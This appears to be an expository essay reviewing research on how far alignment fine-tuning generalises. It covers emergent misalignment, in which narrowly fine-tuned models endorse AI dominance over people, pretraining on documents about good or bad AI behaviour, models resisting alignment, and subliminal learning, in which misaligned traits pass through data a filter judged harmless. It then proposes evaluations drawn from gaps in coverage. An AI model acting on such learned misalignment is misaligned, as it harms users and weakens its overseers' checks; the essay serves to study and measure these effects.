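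In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples and found that performance on objective benchmarks kept improving, following a power law. With suitable training, the models also became better at using new knowledge to answer multi-step questions.

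*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* reconciles these findings by measuring how much information an adaptation needs. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, it defines

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length of }P:\ \text{score of }P\text{ with access to }\theta\ \ge\ \delta\},$$

where P is a program that may contain training examples, parameter changes or a prompt. On this definition, the hypothesis holds that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks tested. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been through pretraining took megabytes or even gigabytes, while after post-training much shorter programs reached the same level. A thousand examples can therefore go a long way even though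 more examples keep helping.

But the score in this definition is an average over a distribution of inputs. If the adapted model misbehaves on every input in a region that holds 1% of the test inputs, the score falls by only one percentage point. A short program with a high score is therefore good evidence that behaviour has changed across most of the distribution, but almost no evidence about behaviour in its rare regions.

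### Training on responses alone

One way to test locality is to remove the instructions from the fine-tuning data. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* found that a model trained this way still follows instructions. An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently ran a similar experiment with a method they call response tuning, and added human ratings and a test of refusals (*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*).

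They trained four base models on three instruction sets, with and without the instructions, and had people rate the answers to 805 new instructions. For Llama 3.1 8B, raters found these shares acceptable:

| Training set | Instructions and responses | Responses only |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 99% | 97% |
| Dolly, 15,000 examples | 96% | 87% |
| LIMA, 1,000 examples | 93% | 87% |

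Without any fine-tuning, only about 5% of the model's answers were acceptable. When raters compared the model trained on responses alone with the one trained with instructions, they called a tie 72% to 82% of the time and otherwise usually preferred the one trained with instructions. An and colleagues found that in the cases where raters preferred it, its answers often had a more suitable format for the request. Both kinds of training gave similar results on most knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, but on school mathematics the Llama model trained on Alpaca responses alone scored 44%, while the one trained with instructions scored 51%.

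The refusal test used the LIMA data with 100, 200 or 500 safety examples mixed in. The responses in these examples decline a request and name the policy behind the refusal. Models trained on the responses alone refused unsafe requests from four published test sets almost as often as models trained on request-response pairs, and they were not noticeably more likely to refuse harmless ones. The response-only models were fine-tuned without any harmful requests, so they must have used what they learned in pretraining to connect each new request to a stated policy.

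This is strong evidence against locality if distance means distance between prompts, since the training set has no prompts. It is weaker evidence if distance means distance between subjects, because a refusal that explains itself also reveals what the request was about, and the test requests probably cover many of the same subjects in similarly plain language. Removing every refusal about, say, financial fraud from the training data and then testing on fraud requests would show whether the training extends to a subject it didn't cover.

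### From English to other languages

Languages provide a more natural test, because a developer can train a model in one language and measure its behaviour in others. In *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used only English data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses to the same prompt. Across 17 languages, the probability that a 1.3-billion-parameter multilingual model would produce toxic text fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

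The transfer was stronger for languages in which the model could match sentences with their English translations. So transfer may depend on distance in the model's own representation, where a sentence and its translation can be close together even if they share no words. An embedding model trained mainly on English could place them far apart, but that distance might have little effect on the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

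Safety behaviour is generally weaker in languages and formats that are rare in the safety data. Avoiding toxic wording may transfer more easily than recognising which requests to refuse, so a result for one behaviour may not hold for another.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour widely

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning an aligned model solely to write insecure code also changed its behaviour in conversations unrelated to code, where it endorsed extremist politics and the dominance of AI over people. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about sport.

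Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied where the bad behaviour spreads. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). For each of the twelve combinations, they fine-tuned a model on 4,100 harmful responses and tested it on all twelve. They counted a response as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

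Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. For example, a model trained to give bad medical tutoring would be more likely to give bad financial tutoring than to write misleading summaries of medical texts. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling someone what to do. The pattern held for three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

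The result was even clearer in an artificial language, where the overlap between subjects could be controlled. After at most 160 training examples of one task in one subject, the rate of "misaligned" answers on that task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five subjects, including one that shared almost nothing with the training subject. On the other five tasks, the rise ranged from about 0 to 78 points.

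Strict locality can't explain these results, at least if distance means difference in subject. But the spread of bad behaviour doesn't prove that good behaviour spreads equally well. Askin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the misaligned models again on good responses from a single combination. Almost all of the twelve combinations brought misalignment close to zero on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects. However, the models had already had extensive safety training before the experiment, so the second round of fine-tuning may only have restored behaviour they had learned earlier. The result doesn't show that 4,100 examples would align a base model equally widely.

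### The share of a behaviour in pretraining

The same team also asked whether misalignment spreads further when the bad behaviour was common in pretraining. Testing this on ordinary text would mean pretraining several large models, so they used the artificial language and a small GPT-2 model. Every task in this language has two valid answers. The team labelled one aligned and the other misaligned, although neither is harmful. In one task, for example, the model reads a sequence of hidden steps and may answer with the last step or the first.

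They pretrained four models in which the misaligned variant made up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the answers. They then alignment-trained each model on the other variant, across every combination of subject and task. Finally, they trained each model for just eight steps on misaligned answers from one combination and measured how often it gave misaligned answers in the other 95.

When the last stage used the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15% and 18% whatever the pretraining share. With the hardest task, it rose from about 7% at the lowest share to 15% at the highest. It also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate on the combination used for training, so stronger misalignment on that combination doesn't explain the wider spread. These results suggest that a model needs to have seen the misaligned variant of a hard task before a few examples can spread the misalignment.

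These figures appear to be total rates, which include any misaligned answers the model already gave before the last stage. A model pretrained only on misaligned answers might have kept more of them through alignment training, which would look like spread. The flat result for the easy task is some evidence against this, because both tests started from the same aligned models. The experiment also covers only two tasks and one small model, and the researchers say it remains open whether the pattern holds in natural language.

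It doesn't directly test the coverage argument either, because the alignment stage covered every combination. But it suggests that two models with the same fine-tuning data can differ in how far a later change spreads.

### What a model does before alignment

The coverage argument assumes that a model falls back on unaligned behaviour where alignment training has no effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to change that fallback with a form of the early exposure described in the previous section. They made synthetic documents about 1% of the pretraining data. Some described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and others AI systems behaving badly. They also trained a separate model on text from which a word filter had removed most discussion of AI.

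All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The test asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios involving deception, power-seeking and similar risks. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503, drawn from textbooks, had no corresponding documents. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action:

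| Pretraining text | Base model, matching questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, matching | After post-training, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

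Adding good examples lowered misalignment far more than filtering did, and most of that advantage survived post-training. The 36-point difference between the first and last rows on matching questions shrank to 22 points. The benefit of filtering shrank from 14 points to 4. (The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and removed neutral technical writing as well as stories about evil machines, so the 31% doesn't isolate the effect of bad examples.)

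Adding bad examples gave a less consistent result. The base model's misalignment rate of 51% could mean that it hardly distinguished the two actions, since picking at random would score 50%. After post-training, it was less misaligned than the unchanged model. But adding bad examples only near the end of base training produced misalignment rates of 67% to 74% on matching questions, and misalignment remained about 10 points above the unchanged model's after post-training.

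The post-training results also support a weaker form of locality. The fine-tuning mixture contained over 100,000 safety examples, yet it lowered the unchanged model's misalignment by only 10 points on the matching questions and slightly raised the rate in the model with good examples. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in content, since the safety data mostly concern toxic or dangerous requests from users, while the test concerns what an AI system does with power or oversight. Training a model to refuse such requests evidently did little to improve its choices in the situations tested.

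Similarity also mattered for the pretraining documents. Long stories with kind, dependable AI characters had much less effect than documents about specific high-stakes decisions. The success on the textbook questions shows some generalisation, but one language model wrote both sets of questions, so they may resemble each other more than either resembles a real deployment. Each condition also had only one pretraining run. The models with added good examples lost 2 to 4 points on average across seven capability benchmarks.

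All four models showed emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. None of the changes to pretraining consistently reduced it, even where they had given a model a better starting point.

### Whether models revert to their pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that alignment is fragile because the alignment data are so much smaller than the pretraining corpus. They treat a language model as a program that compresses all its training data, with larger datasets having more influence on how it does so. Their theorem concerns what happens when further training disturbs such a model. If N is the size of a dataset and Δ is how much worse the model's predictions on it become, then roughly

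$$N_{\text{pretraining}}\,\Delta_{\text{pretraining}}\approx N_{\text{alignment}}\,\Delta_{\text{alignment}}.$$

The Olmo 3 family has about 130 times as much pretraining data as post-training data. If a disturbance raised the loss on pretraining text by 0.001 nats, the loss on post-training data would rise by about 0.13 nats under the relation. This is only an illustration, because the theorem leaves out constant factors.

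One experiment tested whether a model moves back towards pretraining more easily than away from it. The researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on responses from the others. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when a later checkpoint trained on an earlier one's responses than the other way round, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. However, a later checkpoint has had more fine-tuning, so it may simply be better at predicting responses in that style.

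In another experiment, models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews started the second stage with higher scores for positive sentiment, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Training on conversations labelled safe and unsafe produced the same pattern. Scores also fell faster at first in larger models and in models with longer pretraining.

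A model that starts with a high score has further to fall, which could explain why its score drops faster but not why it ends lower. A lower final score also doesn't show that the model returned to its pretraining distribution, because training on negative reviews pushes it towards negative reviews whatever its starting point. Another possible explanation for the effect of longer pretraining is that it may make any change to the parameters more harmful, as Springer and colleagues argued in their work on overtrained models.

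The theorem also doesn't account for the order of training. In the two-mode model of forgetting, training only on new text drives the weight on old text towards zero, however much old text there was. The alignment pretraining results show a similar effect. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1% of base training lowered misalignment on the matching questions to 1%, while spreading 5.5 billion tokens throughout lowered it only to 9%. After post-training, misalignment was 15% with the late examples and 13% with the spread-out ones. The amount of data may therefore help an effect last, but it doesn't determine behaviour alone.

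Tice and colleagues also tested for reversion directly by fine-tuning their finished models on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Misalignment stayed roughly at its post-training level, which counts against a general tendency to revert during any further training. This doesn't rule out reversion when the new data oppose the alignment training. Ji and colleagues tested that case, but they acknowledge that their theorem assumes a particular distribution of data and that they have not tested the effect across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

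### What a density map shows about reach

A density map can show whether the alignment data cover few regions and which regions have no examples, but not how far a change in behaviour extends from each example.

Distance on the map may not predict how readily fine-tuning changes transfer. Wettig and colleagues found that groups of web-page embeddings follow topic much more closely than format, but emergent misalignment spread easily between topics and less easily between tasks. A map might therefore place medical tutoring far from financial tutoring, even though changes transfer readily between them, and close to medical summaries, where transfer is weaker. Labelling each example by task and comparing the corpora within each task would reduce this problem.

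The map also shows a text's topic more clearly than the behaviour it recommends. The synthetic documents about good and bad AI behaviour described similar scenarios, so they would probably fall in mostly the same regions, but they had very different effects on the base model.

Reading the fine-tuning data doesn't always reveal how it will change a model's behaviour. Askin and colleagues trained a Llama model on up to 1,200 responses from misaligned versions of the same model, after a judge model had removed the responses it considered misaligned. The trained model gave misaligned answers 58% of the time on average, compared with 7% before training. When the training responses were solutions to mathematics problems instead, the rate was 26%. This is called subliminal learning, because harmless-looking text transmits a trait of the model that wrote it. A density map that omits which model wrote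 the responses can't account for this effect.

Measuring how far alignment fine-tuning reaches requires testing the model on prompts at different distances from the alignment examples. If the effect of fine-tuning is local, failures should become more common as prompts get further from the nearest example. If the failure rate stays level, alignment extends beyond the examples, at least for the behaviour and distances tested. A rising rate is harder to interpret, because more distant prompts may also be more difficult.

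### Sampling an evaluation from coverage gaps

Ordinary safety tests tend to resemble safety training data, so they can miss failures on requests that the data doesn't cover. A random sample of user queries can miss them too. Suppose these uncovered requests make up 0.5% of all requests, and a model fails on 40% of them and 1% of the rest. The overall failure rate is only 1.2%. A random test of 1,000 requests would include about five uncovered ones, with perhaps two failures among them. A test of 200 uncovered requests would produce about 80 failures.

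An evaluation that makes use of the density comparison could proceed as follows:

1. Choose one behaviour, such as correcting a user's false belief instead of agreeing with it.
2. Map only the fine-tuning examples that teach this behaviour. A region full of programming exercises may still contain no examples of correcting someone.
3. Select perhaps thirty gaps that passed the earlier checks for artefacts, and thirty well-covered regions for comparison.
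4. Write prompts from randomly chosen pretraining passages in each region. The same kind of false belief could appear in an ordinary question, a laboratory report or a comment in a program.
5. Ask neutral questions about the same material, to check that the model has the knowledge the task requires.
6. Collect several responses to each prompt and have graders score them without knowing which region they came from.

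The neutral questions matter because density predicts accuracy poorly. If a model fails to correct a false claim about property law, it may not know the law, and more training in honesty wouldn't fix that. Tests of refusal also need harmless requests on similar subjects in each region, since otherwise a model that refuses everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score.

Prompts also differ in how much room they leave for bad behaviour. An open question about a risky investment can have a harmful but coherent answer, while a request to summarise a mathematical passage leaves less room for one. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, prompts that a judge model rated as leaving more room tended to have higher failure rates. Gap prompts and comparison prompts should therefore have similar ratings. Otherwise, a difference in failure rates between the two groups may come from the kinds of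 request they contain.

The number of prompts depends on the difference one wants to detect. With failure rates f₁ and f₂ in the two groups, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\big[f_1(1-f_1)+f_2(1-f_2)\big]}{(f_1-f_2)^2}$$

prompts in each group. For rates of 5% and 2%, that is about 585. Several responses to one prompt don't count as separate prompts, and prompts from one region tend to succeed or fail together, so twenty prompts from each of thirty regions are more informative than 600 from a single region. Resampling whole regions gives a fair estimate of the uncertainty.

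If the aim is to predict everyday performance, the average should weight each region by how often users make requests of that kind. For deliberate misuse, the worst regions matter more than the average. The worst of thirty results will look bad partly by chance, so that region needs a second test with new prompts.

A higher failure rate in the gaps in coverage is only a correlation. To test locality directly, developers can remove the alignment examples from a well-covered region, replace them with the same number from other regions, and retrain the model. If behaviour in that region gets much worse, local coverage matters, but if it hardly changes, examples elsewhere were enough to teach it. Repeating this for several regions and behaviours would show which kinds of alignment training need broad coverage.

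After adding examples to fill some of the gaps, developers should also test the model on the gaps they left unfilled. If the model improves only on the filled gaps, each remaining gap would need its own examples. If it improves on the others too, a modest number of varied examples may be enough.
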